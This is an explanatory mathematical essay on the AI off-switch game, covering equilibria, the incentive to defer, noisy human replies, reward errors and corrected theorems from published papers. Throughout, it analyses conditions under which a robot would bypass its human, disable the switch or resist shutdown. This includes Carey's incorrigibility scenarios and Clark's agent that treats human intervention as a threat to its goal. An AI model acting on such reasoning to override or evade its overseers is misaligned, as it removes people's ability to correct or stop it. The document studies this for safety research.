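The table of H's strategies lets us find all the Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. When R acts, H is indifferent among her eight strategies. Acting is R's best choice against the six for which deferring is worth no more than 1.4, which gives six equilibria. When R defers, H has only one best strategy, which gives a seventh. Shutting down is never best for R, since acting is always worth more, so these seven are the only equilibria among the 24 combinations of strategies.

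The problem arises even without R's uncertainty. Wängberg and colleagues also tabulate the game for each sign of U_a separately. When U_a is positive and H is rational, the Nash equilibria they mark include the one in which R acts and H would switch it off. Harsanyi's transformation does not remove the problem, because he defined the equilibria of the original game as the Nash equilibria of the Bayesian game, and "act, always switch off" is one of these. He called constructing the Bayesian game only a partial answer, because an analyst still has to choose a suitable solution concept for it.

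The flaw in the equilibrium is H's strategy at the points that play never reaches. If R did ask her about a booking worth 8, her strategy would require her to turn down 8 in favour of 0. She wouldn't do this, and R, which knows she is rational, has no reason to expect it.

Subgame perfection turns this objection into a rule. A proper subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game on its own. It starts at a decision point that is alone in its information set, includes everything that can follow, and does not split any other information set. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also a Nash equilibrium in every proper subgame. The off-switch tree has three proper subgames, one at each of H's decision points. H is the only player in each, so she must choose whatever is best for her. Her only remaining strategy is to allow 8 and 2 and stop −10, and R has only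 one best response to it, so only one of the seven Nash equilibria is subgame perfect.

Wängberg and colleagues use the word "subgame" more loosely, for everything that follows a given result of Nature's moves. Each such part of the tree begins at one of R's decision points, which all belong to the same information set. R does not know which of these points it is at, so it cannot treat what follows as a separate game.

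According to the abstract of Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, perfectness was meant to exclude equilibria that prescribe irrational behaviour in subgames that play does not reach. Economists often illustrate it with threats. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) describes an established firm that threatens a price war against any newcomer. If a newcomer enters anyway, the war would leave the firm with 0, while sharing the market would bring it 50, so the threat is not credible. The firm would still benefit if the newcomer believed the threat, because it would then keep the whole market and earn 300.

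H does not gain in this way. If R believes that she would always switch it off, her expected payoff falls from 4.4 to 1.4. Her case is closer to another of Rasmusen's examples, in which two players want to choose the same size of disk and both prefer large to small. If the second player's strategy is always to choose small, the first player chooses small as well, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Both are worse off in this equilibrium, but neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

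A human and a robot with identical payoffs would choose the best combination, worth 4.4, if they could agree on a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the game as cooperative, but Wängberg and colleagues treat it as non-cooperative because the two players may have different ideas about what is good for H. Without a joint plan, a robot with a mistaken view of H might never find out. If it expects her to stop everything, it never asks, so it never sees her allow a good booking.

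Rasmusen's second argument against such equilibria relies on small mistakes. Suppose R means to act but defers by accident one time in a hundred. If H switches R off whenever it defers, her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1.4 = 1.386. If she stops only the terrible booking, the payoff is 1.386 + 0.01 × 4.4 = 1.43. She is no longer indifferent, so always switching R off is no longer a best response.

Subgame perfection depends on the order of moves, which the table of strategies and payoffs leaves out. According to the abstract of Selten's paper, the concept cannot be detected in the normal form, which is a table of this kind. Suppose instead that H sets the switch after learning what the booking is worth to her but before R chooses, and that R cannot see the setting. The table of strategies and expected payoffs stays the same. But R now moves last, and its information set contains six points, one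 for each combination of a booking and a setting. Any part of the tree that starts at one of H's points would include only some of these six, so the game has no proper subgames. The equilibrium in which H always switches R off and R acts is then subgame perfect, although the argument from small mistakes still counts against it. In the original game, subgame perfection can rule out this equilibrium because H decides after R has asked.

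### Why the robot's beliefs need no further analysis

In many games with hidden types, subgame perfection is too weak. Bonanno's envelope game has no proper subgames, because the player who moves last does not know what is in either envelope, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. For such games economists normally use perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It adds a belief at every information set, which gives a probability for each point in the set. Each choice must be best given these beliefs and the other players' strategies, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

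Rasmusen works through a version of the disk game in which Jones can learn about the payoffs from Smith's choice. Three possible sets of payoffs, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Smith knows which set is the true one and moves first, and Jones sees Smith's choice but not the payoffs. Suppose Smith chooses large under A and B and small under C. When Jones sees large, he can rule out C, and his probability for A rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. If Smith had a different strategy, the same choice would lead Jones to a different belief. An analyst therefore has to propose strategies, calculate the beliefs they produce, and then check that the strategies are best given those beliefs.

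The off-switch game reverses the order, since the uninformed player moves first. Only Nature moves before R, so play always reaches R's information set, and H's strategy cannot change the probabilities there. R's beliefs therefore equal the prior of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in every equilibrium.

H's information sets may go unreached, because R may act or shut down without asking her. In other games, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero at an unreached set, and the analyst may have to choose the beliefs there by some other means. But each of H's sets contains only one point, so she knows where she is, whether or not R was supposed to ask her. Requiring her to choose well at each point is the same as subgame perfection. The two concepts therefore select the same solution, in which R defers and H stops only the booking worth −10.

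### A switch that ignores the booking

In the tree for the faulty switch, chance moves replace H's three decision points. Each lets the booking go ahead with the same probability p, and the payoffs at the twelve terminal nodes are unchanged.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare R's choices for a given value of U_a. Deferring is worth

p × U_a + (1 − p) × 0

The value of deferring is a weighted average of U_a, the value of acting, and 0, the value of shutting down, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the booking is worth 8 and p is 0.7, deferring is worth 5.6, less than the 8 from acting. If the booking is worth −10 and p is still 0.7, deferring is worth −7, less than the 0 from shutting down. Deferring can equal the better alternative, for example when the booking is good and the switch always lets it through.

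Uncertainty about U_a does not help. Let X be 1 if the switch lets the booking through and 0 if it does not, so that deferring has the payoff X × U_a. Because X and U_a are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values:

E[X · U_a] = E[X] · E[U_a] = p · E[U_a] ≤ max{E[U_a], 0}

The right-hand side is the value of acting or of shutting down, whichever is higher. With this kind of switch, deferring is never the better choice, however unsure R is about the booking.

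Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to an earlier result on the shutdown problem. In 2015, Soares and his co-authors tried to add to a robot's utility function so that the robot would accept being switched off but otherwise behave the same. At best, they could make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

The rational H and the random switch can stop bookings equally often and still give R very different results. H allows the booking when it is worth 8 or 2, which happens with probability 0.7. Compare her with a random switch that also has p = 0.7:

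| Value of the booking | Probability that H allows it | Contribution to expected value | Probability that the switch allows it | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −2.10 |
| **Total** | | **4.4** | | **0.98** |

The difference of 3.42 is the covariance between X and U_a, which measures how far the reply and the value of the booking vary together:

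E[X · U_a] = E[X] · E[U_a] + Cov(X, U_a)

Asking H is worth 0.7 × 1.4 + 3.42 = 4.4, where 3.42 is the covariance. For the switch, the covariance is 0. Acting without asking is worth 1.4, so R should ask a person who allows 70 per cent of bookings only if the covariance is above 1.4 − 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.42.

The covariance is also 0 if H always switches R off, since her reply is the same for every type. In the equilibrium where R acts because it expects this, R treats her like a random switch with p = 0. R can expect this of a broken switch, but a rational H would not always switch R off if R asked her.

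## The incentive to defer when the human knows her own utility

In the booking example, R gains 3 by asking H and would lose by asking a random switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure both effects with the incentive to defer, Δ, which is the expected value of deferring minus the value of R's better alternative, acting or shutting down. R defers to H when Δ is positive and relies on its own judgement when Δ is negative.

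### A formula for the incentive

Let π(U_a) be the probability that H allows the action when it is worth U_a to her. Averaged over R's belief, deferring is worth E[π(U_a) · U_a], acting is worth E[U_a] and shutting down is worth 0. Therefore

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers is the same as taking the smaller of the two differences, so we can also write

Δ = min{ E[−U_a · (1 − π(U_a))], E[U_a · π(U_a)] }

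The left-hand term is R's gain from deferring instead of acting. It depends only on the actions that H stops, and it is positive if those actions would have done more harm than good. The right-hand term is R's gain from deferring instead of shutting down, and it depends only on the actions that H allows. R has a reason to defer only if both terms are positive.

### Theorem 1: a rational human

For a rational H, π(U_a) is 1 if U_a is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has two parts:

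1. If H is rational, Δ is never negative.
2. If R also gives positive probability both to U_a > 0 and to U_a < 0, Δ is positive.

To prove it, put the rational π into the second formula. H stops only actions with a negative value, and the only ones she allows are worth 0 or more, so

Δ = min{ E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0), E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0) }

Δ is the smaller of the two products, and neither product can be negative, so Δ can't be negative either. If U_a has a positive probability of being positive and a positive probability of being negative, both products are positive, and so is Δ.

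The products are the expected harm from the bad cases and the expected benefit from the good ones. In the booking example, they are 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. Δ is the smaller of the two, 3, which matches the 4.4 − 1.4 from the game tree.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of R's belief, so it holds even when R is very confident that the action is good. Neth gives a version of the hotel example in which R's belief is uniform from −10 to 90, so R is 90 per cent sure H wants the booking. Acting has an expected utility of 40 and deferring has one of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so R still asks, though it gains only 0.5.

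Δ is positive only if R believes the utility could be either positive or negative. If R's belief were uniform from 10 to 110, R would be just as unsure of the exact value, but Δ would be 0 because H would allow every booking in that range.

A normal distribution always includes both signs. Suppose R's belief about U_a has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. The action is bad for H with probability 0.31, and the average loss in those cases is 1.28, so Δ is about 0.31 × 1.28 = 0.40. More exactly, deferring to a rational H is worth

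E[max{U_a, 0}] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. This gives 0.691 + 0.704 = 1.396, against 1 for acting. The same formula gives the other values here:

| Mean of R's belief | Standard deviation | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.40 |

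Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same pattern for normal beliefs, where Δ rises with the standard deviation and falls as the mean moves away from 0 in either direction. Means of 1 and −1 give the same Δ, although without H's help R would act if the mean were 1 and shut down if it were −1.

### Corollary 1: a robot that is certain

Now suppose R is certain that U_a equals some number u. The expectations disappear from the definition of Δ, leaving

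- Δ = −u · (1 − π(u)) if u is 0 or more
- Δ = u · π(u) if u is negative

Neither expression can be positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' printed formula appears to have the two cases swapped, but this does not affect their conclusion. If R is certain that the booking is worth 8, and H refuses good bookings by mistake one time in ten, then Δ is −8 × 0.1 = −0.8, so R books without asking.

According to Corollary 1, deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of the utility u if and only if H is rational, though strictly only her reply to that value of u matters. When H is rational, Δ is exactly 0, so R gains nothing by asking her, and even a slight cost or risk of error would lead R to bypass her.

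*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where H first sends R information about her preferences. If H is fully rational, R never disables the switch. If she is only boundedly rational, R must be uncertain about her utility, or it will disable the switch.

A robot that is certain of H's utility function, and right about it, does her no harm by ignoring her mistakes, but a robot that is certain and wrong reasons in exactly the same way. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes an agent that regards its objective as settled. It sees no corrective value in being overruled, so it treats the human power to intervene only as a threat to its goal. Clark argues that a correctly specified concern for human welfare would stop the agent from destroying humanity but not from making an override less likely. He accepts that an agent uncertain about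 its objective would prefer to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational.

### A human who makes mistakes

People are more likely to choose wrongly when little depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisily rational H, who follows a logistic policy:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

The parameter β measures how noisy her choices are. As β approaches 0, she becomes fully rational. As it grows, her reply approaches a coin toss. In the booking example with β = 4, we get:

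| Value of the booking | R's probability | Probability that H allows it | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.622 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 0.3 | 0.076 | −0.23 |
| **Total** | | | **3.54** |

Δ is 3.54 − 1.4 = 2.14, so H's mistakes lower Δ by 0.86, but R still has a good reason to ask. She often refuses the mediocre booking, where a mistake loses only 2 units of utility, and rarely allows the terrible one. If she tossed a coin, deferring would be worth half of 1.4, and Δ would be −0.7.

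R stops deferring when β reaches about 22. At that point H refuses the perfect booking 41 per cent of the time and allows the terrible one 39 per cent of the time. R keeps deferring until H is this unreliable because R's own guess is also poor.

Theorem 2 separates H's usefulness from the cost of her interference. If R's belief is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

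Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which H becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her increases. A correction is a reply that overrides R's best guess. If μ is positive, R would have acted, so H corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, R would have shut down, so she corrects it by allowing the action.

The derivation uses a property of the normal distribution known as Stein's lemma. For a normal variable X and a suitable function f,

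E[X · f(X)] = μ · E[f(X)] + σ² · E[f′(X)]

With π as f, deferring is worth μ · E[π] + σ² · E[π′]. If μ is positive, we subtract μ, the value of acting, and μ · E[π] becomes −μ · (1 − E[π]). This is −|μ| times the probability of a correction, since H corrects R by switching it off, which happens with probability 1 − E[π]. If μ is negative, we subtract 0, and μ · E[π] is already −|μ| times the probability of a correction, which in this case means that H lets R act.

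The term |μ| · Pr(correction) is R's expected loss if corrections were equally frequent but random, as with a faulty switch. The other term, σ² · E[π′], is the covariance between H's reply and U_a. This covariance also accounted for the difference between H and the random switch in the game tree. For a belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and an H with β = 1, the covariance is 0.56 and the probability of a correction is 0.35. Δ is then 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21, about half of what it would be with a rational H.

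For a logistic H, the average slope is

E[π′] = (1/β) · E[π · (1 − π)]

The average slope is therefore small if β is large, because her reply then hardly depends on what the action is worth. It is also small if her reply is almost completely predictable, because π · (1 − π) is then close to 0.

Wängberg and colleagues object that normal beliefs and logistic errors are typically unrealistic assumptions. The decomposition does not depend on them if we write it with the covariance itself:

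Δ = Cov(π(U_a), U_a) − |E[U_a]| · Pr(correction)

In the booking example with β = 4, this is 2.72 − 1.4 × 0.41, which again comes to about 2.14.

If we keep the normal belief and the logistic H, Δ is positive, and R should defer, exactly when β < σ² / (2|μ|). To see why, take μ to be positive and suppose R learns that the action is worth either u or −u, with u positive. R's odds that the action is good are then exp(2μu/σ²) to 1, and the odds that H replies correctly are exp(u/β) to 1. R should defer if H is more likely to be right than R is, which is true when 1/β > 2μ/σ². This condition is the same for every u, so it also holds when R does not know u. The argument for a negative μ is the same with the signs reversed.

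For the belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, R asks as long as β is below 2. If the mean is 0, R has no best guess of its own and asks no matter how noisy H is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, in which a driverless car takes a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child can hardly judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

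### Deferring and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning behind Theorem 1 "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved the best-known version in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose one of several options f and can first learn, free of charge, which of several mutually exclusive events E has occurred. Good's theorem is

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

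where both maxima are over the options f. The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing at once. Learning cannot lower expected utility, because a person who has learned something can still pick the option she would have picked without it.

In the off-switch game, the events are H's two replies and the options are acting and shutting down. R learns from a rational H's reply whether U_a is negative. In the booking example, R would book after a yes and shut down after a no, which is worth 4.4. The incentive to defer, 3, is therefore the value to R of learning the sign of U_a.

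However, a robot that defers to H can't overrule her, as it could if it only learned her opinion. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents handle uncertainty, similarly distinguishes deferral from clarification, in which the agent asks a question but stays in control. In the booking example, if H decides her reply by tossing a coin, hearing it is worth 1.4 to R, since R can ignore it and book anyway, but deferring to her is worth only 0.7. Good's theorem guarantees that free information never has a negative expected value, but it doesn't cover deference. Deferring is worth as much as hearing H's reply only if R would follow the reply voluntarily.

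Critics have attacked all four premises of the case for deference in Theorem 1: R's payoff is H's utility, H knows that utility and replies accordingly, asking does not itself lower R's payoff, and R values the information it gets.

### A payoff that is slightly wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which errors in a robot's reward function remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a class of games in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. The off-switch game is a simple CIRL game.

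To see how such an error can work, suppose a programming mistake in the booking example gives R a bonus b whenever a booking goes ahead, while H's utility stays the same. Acting is now worth 1.4 + b to R. Deferring is worth 4.4 + 0.7b, because H allows 70 per cent of bookings. The incentive to defer is therefore 3 − 0.3b. R still asks H when b is 5, but it books without asking when b is more than 10, because even the terrible booking is then a gain for R.

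Adam Gleave replied to Carey's criticism in a comment on Freedman and Gleave (2022), *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Gleave pointed out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. As far as he knew, the inventors of CIRL had never claimed it would withstand the errors Carey described, but he granted that the problem is serious. If a robot is convinced that H loves vanilla ice cream, it may attribute her request for chocolate to a bias against admitting her plain tastes.

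Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. He compares a shutdown request to telling a dog to drop something it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner asks. Similarly, a shutdown request is credible evidence that continuing would turn out badly, and an emphatic request is stronger evidence of disaster. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a robot to resist such a request must defend the assumption that the robot is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

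The bonus example supports part of this argument. The incentive to defer survives a small error in the payoff, and it would survive a larger one if acting were more dangerous. But H's refusal can influence R only through what R believes her utility to be, so an error in that belief also weakens the evidence her refusal provides. Carey therefore recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

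Other researchers have tried to make shutdown depend less on what R infers from the command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a framework by Nayebi that ranks several utilities in strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for corrigibility without uncertainty about preferences.

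### Misleading replies

H's reply helps R only if it reflects what she wants. Neth argues that R may not be able to rely on her answer even if she knows exactly what the booking is worth to her. R might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself, or answering falsely for strategic reasons.

He returns to the belief that is uniform from −10 to 90 and supposes that H gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the booking is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

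0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

Acting is worth 40, so R books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

R tolerates so few errors because a good booking gains much more than a bad one loses. Suppose ε is 2 per cent. If H says no, R calculates that she probably means it, and that the chance of a good booking is only about 16 per cent. But a good booking gains 45 on average, while a bad one loses 5. A booking that H has refused is therefore still worth about 2.8 on average, so R prefers to go ahead. Neth notes that R can prefer this at any positive error rate if it is confident enough in advance.

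Neth accepts that R is right to overrule H here if R's initial belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, and now they have to supply a reasonable belief about those preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth asks us to imagine a robot that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange permanently, and we would very much want that robot to ask first.

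A robot that ignored the possibility of H making errors would regain the incentive to defer, but it would have serious drawbacks. Neth points out that an agent needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Freedman and Gleave add that a robot that trusts H too much would draw false conclusions if she approved a harmful plan by mistake.

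A better remedy for slips and mishearing is to ask again. Suppose R books after a yes but asks again after a no, and H's errors on the two occasions are independent. With ε at 2 per cent, she wrongly refuses a good booking twice only 0.04 per cent of the time. She now has two chances to allow a bad booking by mistake, but those bookings do little damage. The procedure is worth about 40.46, more than the 40 from acting. Asking again doesn't help if she is lying or deceiving herself, because she would probably give the same wrong answer twice.

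Errors also do less harm if R understands them. In a discussion of Freedman and Gleave's post, one reader argued that an irrational human causes few problems as long as R knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the real danger is a wrong model of her. Theorem 2 fits this view, since R can calculate Δ for a noisy H if it knows β.

### The price of a question

R can respond to H's errors by asking more often, but questions take up her time and attention, and R has to wait for the answers. If a question reduces utility by c, deferring in the booking example is worth 4.4 − c, and R asks only if c is less than 3. Δ is therefore the most utility R would give up to consult her.

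For everyday actions, a robot loses very little by not asking first. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. An optimal robot will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when it is not quite sure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the same rule for language-model agents, which ask a question only if the largest expected gain in information outweighs the burden of the interaction.

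Freedman and Gleave do not settle whether such a robot is corrigible. It acts without giving H a chance to stop it, but it still shuts down if she tells it to. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated.

The drawbacks of asking H matter less when the possible harm is great. Suppose R would otherwise take an action with a 0.001 chance of reducing H's utility by 10,000. Asking a rational H would prevent an expected loss of 10, so R would ask even if the question itself lowered H's utility by 5. But R will ask only if it has considered the danger and given it roughly the right probability.

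Freedman and Gleave suggest reducing human error by asking H only about small, simple steps that she can judge easily, but this adds to the burden of asking her, because the number of questions grows with the number of steps. The reader who stressed the problem of wrong models of H also doubted that small steps are always easy to judge. For example, nobody could tell whether a robot's plan was safe by approving the individual bits it sent over an internet connection.

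Shutting down can also forfeit future utility. In the original game it is worth 0, because there is nothing left to do afterwards. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which R has two possible actions. If H tries to switch R off when it proposes the first, R learns that this action is bad for her, but the other might still be good for her in the remaining 99 rounds. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore stay on and propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving H a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves R on. If she tries to switch R off when she could have said "wait", R can conclude that neither action is worth staying on for.

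Asking can also change what H wants, but Good's theorem assumes that learning affects neither the options nor their utilities. Neth sets this complication aside but notes that a robot might have an incentive to change H's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Robots that avoid information

Neth's other objection is that R might not want the information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and some theories of rational choice reject that rule. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, an agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, including being misled by new evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable.

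Agents without precise probabilities can also have reason to ignore information. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, studied an agent that uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. New information can leave such an agent more uncertain, and ignoring it can lead to the decision with the best guaranteed result.

Even an agent that maximises expected utility may prefer not to get more information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule. Neth thinks that even an agent that always does so should have some doubt about it, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can break down. In the example with the uniform belief from −10 to 90, a 2 per cent chance that R will mistake H's yes for a no,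 or her no for a yes, has the same effect as a 2 per cent chance that she answers wrongly. Asking is then worth 39.68, less than the 40 from acting without asking.

Some decision theorists use the first part of this argument against the alternative theories. They think a rational agent should never pay to avoid free information, but agents that follow these theories sometimes would. A designer could likewise choose not to build such agents. Neth replies that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and might want their robots to be too.

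In the original game, deferring to a rational H gives the same payoff as acting when the booking is good and the same as shutting down when it is bad, so deferring is never worse than either and is sometimes better than each. R therefore doesn't need precise probabilities or risk neutrality to prefer deferring. R also doesn't have to update its beliefs, because H's reply takes effect automatically.

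This reply depends on H being rational and on R being unable to overrule her. If she might allow the terrible booking by mistake, a robot that judges each option by its worst outcome would shut down rather than ask, which is safe but not much use to her. If R stays in control after hearing H's answer, as in Freedman and Gleave's version of the game, it has to interpret that answer and decide whether to obey, so Neth's doubts about updating apply in full.

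## Human error as a second part of the type

The noisily rational human's replies follow a fixed curve π, which gives the probability that she allows an action of a given value. R needs nothing more for its calculation, but she does not really choose her replies, so she is not a player in the usual sense. Standard game theory assumes that players are perfect maximisers, according to *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018).

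Wängberg and colleagues objected that the original analysis of the off-switch game was not fully game-theoretic. They applied the Harsanyi transformation twice so that both players are rational but the human, H, can still make mistakes. The first application makes H's utility function part of her type, and the second adds her mistakes to it.

### A rational stand-in for a human who errs

A p-rational human picks the better of two replies with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Wängberg and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that a p-rational human with utility function u behaves like a perfectly rational one whose utility function is u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p.

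The proof is that if there are only two replies, the one that is not best must be the worst, and the worst reply under u is the best reply under −u.

If the booking is worth 8 and H replies correctly 90 per cent of the time, she allows it nine times in ten. H_r, a human who never makes mistakes, would allow it equally often if H_r's value for the booking were random, with a 0.9 probability of being 8 and a 0.1 probability of being −8.

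H_r's type is a pair (U_a, k), where k is 1 or −1. She values the booking at k × U_a and allows it if this is positive. Wängberg and colleagues call the human "anti-rational" when k is −1. The word describes the real H, who is making a mistake, but H_r does what is best by her own utility function in both cases. R's payoff is U_a for either value of k, because R still works for the real H.

### The larger tree

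In the new tree, Nature moves twice before R does, first drawing 8, 2 or −10 as before and then drawing k. H_r sees both results, but R sees neither. Six paths now lead to R's turn, and one dashed line joins R's six decision points. R still has three strategies. H_r has a decision point for each of her six types, which gives her 2⁶ = 64 strategies.

The paths where k is 1 have the same payoffs as in the smaller tree. On the other paths, if the booking goes ahead, R's payoff is U_a and H_r's is −U_a. Shutdown gives both players 0 on every path.

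Wängberg and colleagues then merge the paths on which U_a has the same sign, which leaves four cases. If H is right 90 per cent of the time, the booking example looks like this:

| Case | Probability | H_r's reply | R's average payoff from acting | R's average payoff from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good booking, rational | 0.63 | Allow | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Good booking, anti-rational | 0.07 | Switch off | 6.29 | 0 |
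| Bad booking, rational | 0.27 | Switch off | −10 | 0 |
| Bad booking, anti-rational | 0.03 | Allow | −10 | −10 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **1.40** | **3.66** |

Each case also has its own payoff table, with the Nash equilibria marked. When the human is anti-rational, R acts in every equilibrium if the booking is good and shuts down in every equilibrium if it is bad. R defers in an equilibrium only when the human is rational, and even then it does equally well without asking, by acting if the booking is good and shutting down if it is bad.

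A robot that knew which case it was in would therefore never need to ask. R does not know, because its information set includes all four cases, and for the same reason none of them is a proper subgame. No single action is best in all four, so R cannot choose by solving each case separately. It has to weight the cases by their probabilities, as in the last row of the table.

### Five statistics and two corrections

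The weighted averages depend on five numbers, which Wängberg and colleagues call primary statistics:

| Statistic | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p⁺ | Probability that U_a is 0 or more | 0.7 |
| e⁺ | Average of U_a when it is 0 or more | 6.29 |
| e⁻ | Average of U_a when it is negative | −10 |
| r⁺ | Probability of a correct reply when U_a is 0 or more | 0.9 |
| r⁻ | Probability of a correct reply when U_a is negative | 0.9 |

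The probability that U_a is negative, p⁻, is 1 − p⁺. In its correct form, their main result, Theorem 9, gives R's three choices these expected values:

- Shut down: 0
- Act: p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻
- Defer: p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻

When R defers, it gets a nonzero payoff only if H allows the action. The left-hand term covers good actions that H correctly allows, and the right-hand term covers bad actions that she allows by mistake.

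Wängberg and colleagues' printed theorem has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻, although their proof has the right factor. For a perfectly rational H in the booking example, the printed formula would make deferring worth 4.4 − 3 = 1.4, the same as acting, so R would gain nothing by asking someone who is always right.

Corollary 10 compares acting with deferring. If we subtract the value of deferring from the value of acting, we find that R should act without asking when

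p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0

The left-hand term is the benefit R would lose because H refuses good actions. The right-hand term is negative, and its size is the harm H would prevent by stopping bad ones. R bypasses H if the lost benefit is greater than the prevented harm.

The printed condition, −p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0, can never hold because e⁻ is negative, so neither term can be positive. Taken literally, it means that no robot would ever prefer acting to asking, however unreliable the human. The error comes from omitting the term p⁺e⁺, which is missing from the condition and the first two lines of the proof but appears in the third. The algebra is correct from there on.

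### How reliable the human has to be

In the booking example, p⁺e⁺ is 4.4 and p⁻e⁻ is −3. If H is equally reliable with good and bad bookings, and r is the probability that she is right, deferring is worth

4.4r − 3(1 − r) = 7.4r − 3

This is more than the 1.4 from acting if r is above 4.4/7.4, or about 59.5 per cent.

The same calculation works for any belief. Write G for p⁺e⁺, the expected benefit from good actions, and L for −p⁻e⁻, the expected harm from bad ones. R should defer when

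r > max{G, L} / (G + L)

For Russell's hotel, with values spread evenly from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so H must be right more than 69 per cent of the time. For Neth's version, with values from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so H must be right more than 98.8 per cent of the time. Neth's robot therefore stops asking when H's error rate reaches 1.2 per cent. The threshold is lowest, at 50 per cent, when G equals L and acting without asking has the same expected value for R as shutting down.

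H may also be better at one kind of reply than the other. If she is cautious and always stops the terrible booking, R should ask her as long as she allows at least 32 per cent of the good ones. If she is trusting and allows every good booking, R should ask her as long as there is any chance that she stops the terrible one, since asking can then only prevent harm.

These thresholds support a point Clark takes from work by Milli and co-authors: if people are not perfectly rational, a robot with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. How far R can rely on the thresholds depends on how well r⁺ and r⁻ describe H's mistakes.

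### Errors that depend on the stakes

Wängberg and colleagues claim that their five statistics are necessary and sufficient for analysing the game, whatever R believes about U_a and however H's mistakes depend on it. The five are not all necessary, because the probabilities and averages enter the formulas only through the products p⁺e⁺ and p⁻e⁻. These two products, together with r⁺ and r⁻, would be enough. The more important claim, that the five are sufficient, is also false.

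The logistic human with β = 4 is a counterexample. She allows the perfect booking with probability 0.881 and the mediocre one with probability 0.622, so on average she is right about a good booking with probability

r⁺ = (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.622) / 0.7 = 0.807

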